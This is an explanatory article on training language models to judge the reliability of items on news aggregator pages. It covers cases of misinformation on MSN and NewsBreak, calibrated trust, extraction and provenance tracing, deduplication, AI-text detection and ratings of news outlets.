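# Teaching language models to judge source reliability on mixed-quality aggregator pages

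## What aggregator pages contain and what calibrated trust means

An aggregator page is a page on a news portal or syndication site that shows items from many publishers under one web address. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, and NewsBreak, an American local-news app, both run such pages. The portal writes little of what it shows. It buys some items, gets others for free, and often uses software to choose and order them. Readers see one logo and one layout, although the items may have come from an international news agency, a mattress company and an unsupervised program.

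Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, encounter aggregator pages in the web text they learn from, and many also encounter them when they search the web while answering. A model that trusts everything on one site equally will believe a mattress company too much and a news agency too little. Training a model to judge source reliability means teaching it to trust each item as far as the item's origin deserves. The origin is the publisher, company or program that first produced the item, not the site that shows it.

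### One page, item by item

Imagine a portal's front page on a weekday morning, with five items on it.

The top story is a Reuters report on an interest-rate decision. Reuters is an agency that sells its reports to other outlets, and the portal pays for a licence to run this one. The story is a syndicated copy, meaning an item that another site republishes, with or without a licence. If the portal has not changed it, the story deserves as much trust as Reuters does.

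The next item is a paid placement, an advertisement formatted as an article. The mattress company wrote or approved the text and paid for the slot. A small grey "sponsored" tag sits above the headline, but software can easily drop it when converting the page to plain text.

The third item is a press release in which a software firm announces a product. Because the firm is describing its own product, it is probably right about the name and launch date but much less reliable about whether the product is useful.

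A language model wrote the fourth item, about a celebrity's health, with no reporter or editor involved. The fifth began as another outlet's report of a football transfer, which software reworded so that the copy would not match the original. Its facts may be sound because a reporter found them, but the software may have introduced errors that were not in the original.

Filler is the usual word for promotional or machine-written text that a site publishes to fill space or earn advertising money. An item can be both promotional and machine-written. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes The Wire by Acutus, a news site whose supposed reporter emailed an advocacy group for comment. The email included the title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet, and an investigator concluded that AI had probably written it.

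### The mixture in practice

In September 2023 MSN carried an obituary of a former basketball player under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article* reported that it came from a partner publication, Race Track, whose MSN profile linked to an unrelated website, Autogear. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, Charles Seife, who teaches journalism at New York University, traced the obituary to TalkBasket.net, a small specialist site whose text closely resembled a story from the celebrity-news outlet TMZ. Where TalkBasket wrote that Hunter had "played in 67 games" with a career high of 17 points, the MSN version had "performed in 67 video games" and a career high of "17 factors".

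Early reports blamed AI for the obituary. Seife thought it more likely came from an "article spinner", a much older kind of program that replaces words with synonyms to hide copying. He inferred this from the text, since MSN declined to answer questions. MSN had published dozens of such articles within a week, on football, used cars and pay talks at General Motors. Microsoft took the obituary down, but Tangermann reported in *MSN Deletes Plagiarized, Incoherent AI Articles, Then Continues Cranking Out More* that the portal kept running similar pieces.

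The NewsBreak case did more damage because the text read normally. Pearson (2024) investigated the app for Reuters in *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and ‘writes fiction’*. NewsBreak was then the most downloaded news app in the United States and said it had more than 50 million monthly users. It ran licensed stories from Reuters, Fox, AP and CNN alongside local news and press releases that it had scraped from the internet and rewritten with AI. On 24 December 2023, it published a story about a Christmas Day shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never happened. The town's police called the article "entirely false" on 27 December. NewsBreak removed it the next day and attributed the error to its content source, the website findplace.xyz. The site's operators did not respond to Reuters.

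Pearson counted at least 40 times since 2021 that NewsBreak's AI tools had affected communities, through erroneous stories, stories under invented bylines or material copied from competitors. A Colorado food bank had to turn people away three times because NewsBreak had given the wrong hours. NewsBreak replied that its articles about the food bank and a second charity were based on incorrect information on some of the charities' own web pages. If so, the case is difficult for any simple scheme of trust, since most people would look for a charity's opening hours on its own page.

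Both cases became news because they were bad, so they show that the mixture exists but are little help in estimating how common it is. Counts of AI content farms, sites that publish large amounts of machine-written text while looking like ordinary news outlets, give some sense of scale. The best-known count comes from NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources to advertisers, technology companies and others, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) reported 3,006 such sites, more than double the number a year earlier, with 300 to 500 new ones appearing each month. Software from a partner company flags sites with a substantial share of AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove the false positives. The count excludes sites that clearly disclose their use of AI.

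Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, gave the latest figure, 3,749, in mid-July. That is 743 more sites in four months, or about 185 a month, well short of the stated rate. This may be because NewsGuard updates the public number in batches, as its reports page still showed 3,749 after it had posted its August briefings there.

The French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach gave Jordaan a very different count: some 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Manach distrusts automatic detectors and relies on other evidence, such as how many articles one author publishes in a day, whether that author exists, and which sites share an owner or an advertising account. With counts this far apart, nobody has a firm total, and even a firm total wouldn't show what share of a portal's items come from these sites. Manach has a more relevant figure for Google Discover,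 Google's feed of suggested articles. In the summer of 2025, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites it recommended most were AI-generated. Manach works mainly on French sites, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

### When a model can judge a source

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in billions of passages, mostly from the web. Training on each passage slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights. The information learned is spread across those weights, with no record of which page it came from. In fine-tuning, the developers train the same model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to shape how it behaves.

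A trained model can answer from its weights alone or use retrieval-augmented generation. With retrieval, a search system fetches documents when the user asks a question and places them in the prompt, the text the model processes before it replies. The documents don't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't retain them after the conversation ends.

A model can therefore judge a source both when it learns from a text and when it reads one to answer a question. The Bridgeton story shows how different these are. Suppose a crawler, the software that collects web pages for training, had copied the story on 26 December. NewsBreak removed the article two days later, but that would not have changed the copy. The model would have been trained on a fluent local news report, quite possibly without its web address, and nothing in the text would have marked it as false. Anything the model learned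 from the report would have remained until someone retrained it.

A model that fetched the same story while answering a question on 27 December would have been better placed to judge it. It could have seen the address, noticed that no other outlet had the news, and perhaps found the police denial, which did not yet exist on Christmas Eve. Judging at reading time also depends on earlier training, because a web address helps a model only if it has learned what kind of site the address belongs to. A site can also be built to mislead about what kind of site it is. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used material from imitation local-news sites in its answers before the 2026 midterm elections.

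### What reliability is, and what it is not

Source reliability is the share of a source's checkable claims that are true. If a fact-checker checks 200 of a publisher's claims and finds that 190 are true, the publisher's reliability on that sample is 95%. The count excludes opinions and predictions. The figure applies only to the period the claims came from and, strictly, only to their subject, because a publisher may report on football more accurately than on medicine.

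It also needs a decent sample. Nineteen true claims out of twenty also come to 95%, but that result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Sample size matters on aggregator pages because new sites keep appearing with no record at all. A model can judge those sites only by what is typical of their kind of source, so it should be less sure about them.

Popularity is a poor measure of reliability. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys struggling news sites and fills them with AI-written articles. Its owners say the sites draw 50 million page views a month. When the company halted publication, the same reporters wrote in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that its articles had often appeared at the very top of Google News's personalised tab, despite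 plagiarism, fabrication and invented experts. Manach offers one explanation of how deceptive articles can rank so high. Readers were spending longer on them because they were picking them apart in order to complain, and Google's recommendation software treated the extra time as a sign of interest.

Prestige fails for a different reason, which is that a publication can keep its name after the newsroom that earned its reputation is gone. Brown Brothers Media bought *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, which had been reputable publications. Waugh (2026) found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that Quartz, once a well-regarded business site, now gets most of its articles from a single AI-assisted reporter who publishes more than 50 a day. That pace does not prove that the articles are wrong, but it does mean that Quartz's earlier record is weak evidence about this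 year's claims. A model trained on a decade of web text will have seen many of Quartz's older articles.

Good style may be the most tempting substitute, since a model can see style directly and cannot see truth. The Hunter obituary is a neat counterexample. Read charitably, the garbled version still had the right number of games and the right career high. When Seife asked ChatGPT for an obituary of the same man, the prose came back clean and credited Hunter with founding a charity that, as far as Seife could establish, does not exist. (Seife did find one other mention of the charity online, in another mangled obituary on what looked like a news site. A model that counted mentions might have taken it for confirmation.)

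A model should not distrust text just because a machine wrote it. Google told 404 Media that it does not focus on whether a person or an AI produced an article. That principle is defensible because authorship and accuracy are separate questions, but errors get through when nobody checks accuracy either. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* found a copied piece in Google News that addressed "war of stars fans".

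### Calibrated trust, with a worked example

Calibrated trust means believing a source's claims with a confidence that matches how often such claims are true. If a source is right 70% of the time, a model that knows nothing else about one of its claims should give that claim a 70% chance of being true. Usually the model does know something else, and it should adjust the estimate from that starting point. A police denial should lower it sharply, and an independent report of the same event should raise it.

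Take a portal with invented figures. Of the claims on it, 60% come from reporting that is 95% accurate and 25% from promotion, meaning paid placements and press releases, that is 70% accurate. The remaining 15% come from machine-written filler that is 50% accurate. The accuracy of the whole site is the weighted average:

0.60 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 57% + 17.5% + 7.5% = 82%

Suppose a model has learned only this number and trusts every item on the site at 82%. The breakdown for every 1,000 claims is as follows.

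| Origin | Claims | True | False | Actual accuracy | Error of a flat 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% | 13 points too low |
| Promotion | 250 | 175 | 75 | 70% | 12 points too high |
| Filler | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% | 32 points too high |
| Whole site | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 82% | none |

The model's confidence is right on average, since 82% of the claims to which it assigns 82% confidence are true. A test that pools all the claims, as the standard calibration formulas do, would therefore give it a perfect score. But its confidence is 13 points too low for reporting and 32 points too high for filler, and it is off by nearly 16 points on a typical claim. These errors cancel out when the claims are pooled. Calibrated trust requires confidence to match the share of true claims within each origin.

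The difference matters when the model acts on its confidence. Suppose a chatbot states as fact any claim it holds with at least 80% confidence and hedges on the rest. With flat trust, it states all 1,000 claims as fact, including 180 false ones. With calibrated trust, it states only the 600 claims from reporting, 30 of which are false, and hedges on the other 400, even though 250 of those are true. If the threshold rises to 90%, the flat model hedges on everything, while the calibrated model still states the same 600 claims.

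A single figure for the site also becomes outdated when the mixture changes. If the portal cuts reporting to 35% of its claims and lets filler grow to 40%, the site's average falls from 82% to about 71%, although no origin has become any better or worse. A model with one figure per site is then wrong even on average, while a model with a figure for each origin doesn't need to relearn anything if it can still tell where each item came from.

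## Splitting a page into items and tracing each to its origin

Before a model can decide how much to trust an item based on its origin, its developers have to identify that origin. A crawler saves each web page as HTML, the code that specifies what a browser shows and where. Software then has to split the page into items, look for clues to who produced each one, group the copies, and label the paid and machine-written text. Many of the clues are in the HTML but not in the visible text, so developers who convert pages to plain text too early lose them.

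### Getting the text out of the HTML

An extractor is a program that keeps a page's main text and discards boilerplate such as menus, adverts and cookie notices. Most extractors apply fixed rules to the whole document. *FLUX* (2026) compared two common extractors, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, on the same 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse finished in under 7 hours and Trafilatura in 47, and Resiliparse kept about twice as much text.

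Some of that extra text is probably boilerplate. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extractors on web pages with hand-checked answers. Resiliparse let through 23% of the sample boilerplate phrases, and Trafilatura let through 7%. Foley also sorted the pages by type, and the closest type to a portal's front page is the listing, which shows many items with a summary of each. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when an extractor misses words that belong or adds extra ones.

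| Extractor | Articles | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Trafilatura | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Resiliparse | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The ranking is less informative than the drop from one column to the next, because Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, and there were only 99 listings. In a typical failure, the extractor looks for the one block that holds the article and returns a single item from the list. On the five-item front page described earlier, it might keep the Reuters story and lose the other four.

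The simplest solution to this is to use the front page only as a list of links and fetch each item from its own address, where extractors work well. Some portals put several full stories on one long page, so the software has to find the repeated HTML element that wraps each story and split the page into those elements before extracting anything.

The choice of extractor also affects which items reach the training data. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors on the same crawl and applied the same quality filters to each output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. The mix of items from a portal can therefore differ between the training data and the web for reasons unrelated to the items' quality.

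### Filtering line by line, and what it removes

Tools that judge whole documents leave stray lines behind, and newer methods judge smaller pieces. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 web documents as clean or as some kind of low-quality text. About 86% were clean and 2% were promotion or spam. They then trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to score every line in a much larger sample. Small language models trained on the filtered text needed about a third fewer steps to match the best score on a commonsense test from a model trained on the unfiltered text.

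MinerU-HTML, the second extractor in the table, works on HTML elements instead of lines. A small language model classifies each element as main content or not. *AICC* (2025) scored it at 0.82 on a different test set, where Trafilatura got 0.64. But Foley measured it at about 1.6 seconds a page on a data-centre GPU, compared with a tenth of a second for Trafilatura on an ordinary machine.

Cleaning a page's text can remove the lines that show where an item came from. Henriksson and colleagues' classifier gave the header "FOR IMMEDIATE RELEASE" a score of 0.0055 out of 1, among the lowest of the lines they print. The low score was right by their standard, because the header is not natural prose. But the header also identifies the text below it as a press release, and without it a firm's description of its own product looks like a news report. Removing a "sponsored" tag, a byline or a line crediting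 Reuters also hides information about an item's origin.

The loss hardly affects scores on standard tests. If the correct extraction of a 600-word advertisement includes "Sponsored" and an extractor drops only that word, its F1 score is still above 0.999.

A developer can avoid the problem by reading the labels from the HTML first and storing them separately from the text. Labels are harder to extract than the article itself. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) uses a language model to work out each publisher's page layout from a few example pages, then runs ordinary code on the rest. The system scored 0.98 on article text but got only 76% of metadata fields right, such as author, date and site name. Trafilatura got 57%. (Liu and Srikanth work for the company behind the system, and GPT-5.4 supplied the reference answers for the metadata.) Even so, learning layouts one site at a time should suit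 portals, since a portal puts thousands of items from different origins into the same template.

### Clues to the origin

NPR, the American public-radio network, published Huo's report on imitation local-news sites, and a Kentucky station, WUKY, republished it. In WUKY's copy, the site-name field contains "WUKY" and the author field links to a page on the station's site, so software that relied on either field would credit the station. The copy also has a canonical link to npr.org, a section name of "NPR News" and an NPR story number, which together make the true origin fairly clear.

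A human reader would use the byline and agency credit to trace an item's origin, and on licensed copies these are usually accurate. But anyone can type a false one, and Reuters found stories under invented bylines on NewsBreak. A credit can also be partial, as when a site rewrites a story and adds that an agency contributed to it.

A **canonical link** is a line in a page's HTML that gives search engines the preferred address for a text published at several addresses. A licensed copy often points to the original, as WUKY's does. A site that copies without permission has little reason to do the same and may point to itself. It could also point to Reuters to make its text look like the agency's, so the software should fetch the linked page and check that it carries the same story. Search engines treat the link as a hint. Stan Ventures' *Why AI Search Favors Syndication Over Original Content*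 summarises a test of nine publishers in which canonical links helped, although search tools still indexed and cited some of the copies.

**Publisher field.** Many news pages include structured data, a block of labelled fields that gives search engines the headline, author, publisher and page type. The site fills in these fields itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the Kalamazoo Beacon's code labels its items as news articles, and all 16 are about one congressional candidate. Even an accurate publisher name identifies a newsroom only together with a date, as the sale of *Silicon Canals* showed.

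A site can add the **"sponsored" attribute** to a link's code to tell search engines that someone paid for the link. The attribute describes only the link, not the article around it, so an honest product review may contain links marked this way. Paid links may also lack the attribute, because an advertiser who wants a better search ranking has a reason to ask the site to leave it out.

**Signed content credentials** are stronger evidence than the clues so far, which all depend on the host's honesty. Under a technical standard for provenance written by the C2PA coalition, the publisher computes a hash of the text, a short code that changes if the text changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the text and whether it has changed since.

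The standard began with images and video and only recently added support for text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from Encypher, which sells related services, provides free code for the three text methods in version 2.4 of the standard. A web page can carry the credential, or a link to it, in the head of its HTML. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment block. For plain text, the software encodes the credential as invisible characters at the end, which are meant to survive copying and pasting.

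According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another free library, the standard reserves the invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character. If text-cleaning software strips these characters as noise, the credential is lost.

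Credentials are hard to rely on for aggregator pages. When a portal puts an article into its own template, it discards the original HTML head, and the credential is lost unless the portal takes care to keep it. A rewritten copy no longer matches the hash. If someone alters a file without updating its history, a later party can sign it afresh, and trust then rests on that signer (C2PA, 2025). On an aggregator page that signer may well be the portal, which again leaves the developer knowing only the host. A content farm can also sign its own filler, and C2PA states that a valid credential does not guarantee that the provenance data in it is true.

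A developer can therefore infer very little from a missing credential, but a valid one from a known news agency is strong evidence of origin, and probably the best available.

### Matching copies to one original

A single agency report may be republished on hundreds of sites. If the software treats each copy as a separate report, one claim appears to have hundreds of confirmations, which can mislead a model that later weighs conflicting sources.

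The usual method compares overlapping word sequences. Take this invented sentence:

*The city council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge for repairs.*

The original sentence has 13 words and so 11 three-word sequences, starting with "the city council" and "city council voted". Suppose another site's editor deletes the word "on". The copy has 10 sequences, and 8 of them also occur in the original. The two sentences have 13 different sequences between them, so their Jaccard similarity, the fraction of those sequences that they share, is 8/13, or 62%. Deleting one word from a full article would lower the similarity very little.

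Now suppose an article spinner has replaced six words with synonyms:

*The town board decided on Tuesday to shut the aged bridge for fixes.*

The two sentences share only 1 of 21 three-word sequences, "on Tuesday to", a similarity of 5%, although they report the same fact in the same order. The Brandon Hunter obituary had the same problem, since "played in 67 games" and "performed in 67 video games" have no three-word sequence in common.

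Comparing every pair of documents in a large crawl would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The software runs every sequence in a document through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest one. Each distinct sequence across two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums therefore match only when the sequence that produced that number occurs in both, and the chance of that equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of matching numbers estimates the similarity.

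To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software splits each one into, say, 20 groups of five and looks only at pairs that agree on at least one whole group. For a pair with similarity *s*, the chance of that is:

1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰

At 80% similarity, the method finds almost every pair. It finds the lightly edited bridge sentence about 84% of the time and the spun version about once in 200,000 tries.

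Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because at 5% similarity unrelated articles begin to match on stock phrases. A second pass can look for items published within a day or two of each other that share names, numbers, dates and quotations. This catches many rewrites, but two reporters who covered the same council meeting will also share those details, and merging their stories would discard independent confirmation. It is safer to record "same text" and "same event" separately and to merge automatically only items with the same text.

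The choice of extractor also matters here, because leftover menus and adverts add extra sequences. When Li and colleagues combined the output of their three extractors, a further round of duplicate removal cut the text by 7–8%. Running the same extractor on every copy reduces the problem.

The software must still decide which copy is the original. Choosing the earliest date is unreliable because publication times can be wrong. WUKY's copy of the NPR story has two publication times, 05:00 and 09:00. The gap equals the difference between Kentucky time and universal time, so one field probably holds local time with the wrong label. An error of that size can make a copy appear older than its original. A verified canonical link or a clear agency credit should usually override the date.

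### Marking paid and machine-written text

The trade calls paid placements like the mattress company's article "native advertising". The most reliable way to find it is to look for a disclosure, such as a visible tag, a "partner content" section name or a press-release header. Undisclosed advertising is much harder to detect, and published error rates for detection software are hard to find. A developer can get a rough estimate by collecting disclosed advertisements, removing the disclosures and counting how many a classifier still catches. That estimate is probably optimistic, since advertisers who hide a payment may also write more carefully.

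Detectors of AI text have a much better record, at least on ordinary English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged 2 pages, while a freely available detector flagged 1,593, or about 8%. For an earlier version of Pangram, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.04% (human text flagged as AI) and a false-negative rate of 0.14% (AI text missed). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5% on each kind of text.

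Suppose a portal shows 1,000 items, 150 of them machine-written, and a detector catches all 150. At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, it would probably flag none of the 850 human-written items. At 8%, it would flag about 68 of them, and nearly a third of all its flags would be wrong.

News portals also contain the kinds of text on which detectors do worst, including recent news. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as detectors and found false-positive rates near zero overall, but one model flagged 0.5% (about four) of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Those flags may not have been mistakes, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

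Mixed text is a bigger difficulty. A human may write a story and have AI polish it, or software may reword a human's report. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release. False positives were rare, but rose sharply when "mixed" labels were counted as AI. Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. On 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, the two disagreed on only 10.

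Detectors are also weak on languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine text and the free detector caught 36%. A portal may also run a sound agency report through translation software, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation lists AI translations as outside its detector's scope.

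Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not establish whether a text is accurate. Software that turns a correct table of football results into match reports will mostly write true sentences. NewsGuard's definition of an AI content farm also does not include accuracy. A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote the articles.

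The label is still useful evidence. NewsGuard reports that false claims often start on such sites. It cites one called News 24, which wrote that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship, although Coca-Cola is not a sponsor. But the criteria apply to whole sites, and one site may publish both invented stories and accurate copies. The item should therefore be recorded as probably machine-written, and its reliability should be scored in a later step.

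### The record for each item

Each item ends up with a short record of who made it, where it appeared and when (its provenance metadata). The table shows what two records might look like, with invented confidence figures. The first is for WUKY's copy of the NPR report. The second is for NewsBreak's story about a shooting in Bridgeton that never happened, as a developer might have recorded it after NewsBreak named its source.

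| Field | WUKY copy | Confidence | Bridgeton story | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | wuky.org | 100% | NewsBreak | 100% |
| Origin | NPR | 98% | findplace.xyz | 70% |
| Item type | Reporting | 97% | Machine-written | 60% |
| Date | 30 October 2026 | 99% | 24 December 2023 | 95% |
| Copy group | NPR story and its copies | 98% | No other copy found | 60% |

The confidence figures need checking. A developer can trace a few hundred items by hand and see whether the origins recorded at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. When the clues conflict or are missing, the origin field should contain "unknown". Entering the host's name instead would mean going back to trusting everything on a site equally, which tracing was meant to replace.

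Later steps need these figures because an uncertain origin should lower trust in a claim. Suppose an item has an 80% chance of coming from reporting that is 95% accurate and a 20% chance of being filler that is 50% accurate. The right starting confidence in one of its claims is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If the record listed only the more likely origin, the starting confidence would be 95%.

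## Scoring quality and deciding what to remove from training data

After tracing an item to its origin, a developer has to estimate how reliable that origin is and then decide whether the item belongs in the training data. Experts have rated thousands of news outlets, language models can also rate outlets, and small classifiers can score the text itself. All of these scores are indirect measures of source reliability, and some correlate with it more closely than others.

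### Outlets rated by people

NewsGuard's analysts score a news site out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher is worse, and labels a site at 7 or above "low" or "very low". *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes both systems, and uses both so that its results do not depend on one organisation's judgement.

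Correcting errors and separating out opinion are newsroom habits that probably correlate with accuracy, but a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of a site's claims are true.

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) reported substantial agreement among six sets of expert ratings, even though the raters used different criteria. Together, the sets covered 11,520 domains (site addresses such as reuters.com). Rank correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means that two raters put the domains in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

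The raters agree more on how sites rank than on the scores they give. On a common scale from 0 to 1, NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.58. Of the 60 domains on the fact-checkers' list, 80% scored below 0.60, compared with only 29% of the domains on another rater's list. Much of that gap arises because the groups chose different sites to rate. Still, a developer who applies NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 (0.60 on the common scale) to another rater's scores will remove a quite different set of sites.

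Lin and colleagues also merged the ratings into a single free list. They estimated the missing scores statistically, then extracted the component that the rating sets had most in common, which accounted for 68% of the variation. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Natural News, a health-misinformation site, 0.00. The scores only rank the sites, since even Natural News must publish some true sentences. To turn them into probabilities, a developer would have to check a sample of claims from domains at several points on the scale and measure the share that is true at each.

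Merging ratings removes the quirks of individual raters but keeps any bias they share. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which used MBFC's ratings to study how models judge news brands, calls those ratings contested and Anglophone-centric. Such ratings are probably least useful for small non-English sites, many of which appear on portals.

### Asking a language model

A language model can rate a domain in seconds, including domains that no expert has reviewed. Yang and Menczer (2023) evaluated such ratings in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The 2025 revision tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 7,523 sites from Lin and colleagues' list. Each model received only the domain name and returned a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site.

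The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with each other. The models therefore tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them adds little. If the scores behave like ordinary averages, pooling all nine models would raise the correlation with the experts to only about 0.55. If the models' errors had been unrelated, pooling would have raised it to about 0.87.

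Larger models more often declined to rate a site, while smaller ones more often rated sites they had misidentified. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models, and refusals were more common for less popular sites. All nine also leaned liberal when they rated American political sources, and telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in the expected direction.

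These models date from 2024, and current ones probably recognise more sites. But a model can't have learned about a site that started publishing after the model's training ended, so "no knowledge" is the correct answer for a three-week-old content farm, and developers should prefer a model that gives it.

### AuthorityBench and the trouble with prominence

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested more systematically whether models can tell an authoritative source from an obscure one. They took 10,000 domains from a web-search data set and labelled each with its PageRank, a score from 0 to 9 that Google developed to rank search results. A page has a high PageRank if many pages link to it, especially pages with a high PageRank themselves.

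Five open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters then scored the domains one at a time, in pairs, or in a list, using either the domain name alone or the name and a snippet of text from the site. For pairs and lists, the models could also rank the domains without scoring them, which usually worked less well. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and PageRank on the ten-level scale, first for the name alone and then with the snippet added.

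| Model | One at a time | In pairs | In a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.73 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.43 |

The best result, about 0.75, came from the largest model judging pairs of bare names. Adding text hurt performance most in lists, where the model had to read ten snippets at once. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the model's attention and draws it towards surface features of the writing.

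Text did help when two domains had nearly the same PageRank. Qwen3-32B's scores put these pairs in the right order 75% of the time with text, but only 36% of the time from the names alone, which is below chance. When the gap in PageRank was wide, text lowered accuracy from 99% to 95%. So a page's text may be worth reading when the model can't judge a site by its name, which is usually the case with unfamiliar sites.

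The benchmark also includes 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, each labeled with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. The best correlation was about 0.90 for films and 0.53 for songs. This label seems to measure fame rather than authority.

The last part measures something closer to what a developer wants. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes/no questions on medicine, science and current affairs and collected ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. A model scored the ten pages, kept the best few and answered from those. The scoring went by relevance to the question, by usefulness for answering it, or by the authority of the source, and for authority the model saw only the web addresses. These are the percentages of correct answers when the model kept three pages:

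| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 52 | 58 | 69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58 | 45 | 67 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 58 | 63 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 42 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 55 | 48 | 72 |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points, while filtering by relevance lowered it for four of the five models. With only 120 questions, each figure could be off by 8 or 9 points either way, but the authority filter gave the highest accuracy for every model. The design favours this filter because the questions come from fields where obscure sites often carry plausible wrong answers and official bodies usually have the right one. For topics such as a local shooting or a football transfer, the best source may be a small newspaper.

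PageRank is a weak standard because it measures prominence, not accuracy. The 34 social-media domains in the benchmark have an average PageRank of 6.0, higher than the 378 government domains at 5.7. A model that matched these scores perfectly would, on average, rank social-media sites slightly above government ones.

The models' departures from PageRank often look sensible. Qwen3-32B gave 9 to a regional education department in China whose PageRank was 2. But it also gave 6 to Baidu Tieba, an open forum with a PageRank of 0, apparently because the site is famous. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that a respected specialist blog may have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator. Lin and colleagues note that Google stopped publishing PageRank in 2016, so the labels may also be out of date. The gain on the 120 questions isn't evidence for PageRank either, because the filter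 there used the models' own ratings.

Prominence is an especially poor guide to quality for aggregator pages. Portals attract links because they are large, and a company that buys a respected publication gets the publication's old links along with its name.

### Classifiers that score the text

A quality classifier scores a page by its writing, regardless of the source. Ideally, developers would have a large language model score every page, but that costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices. So developers have a large model label a sample, then train a small model to imitate those labels.

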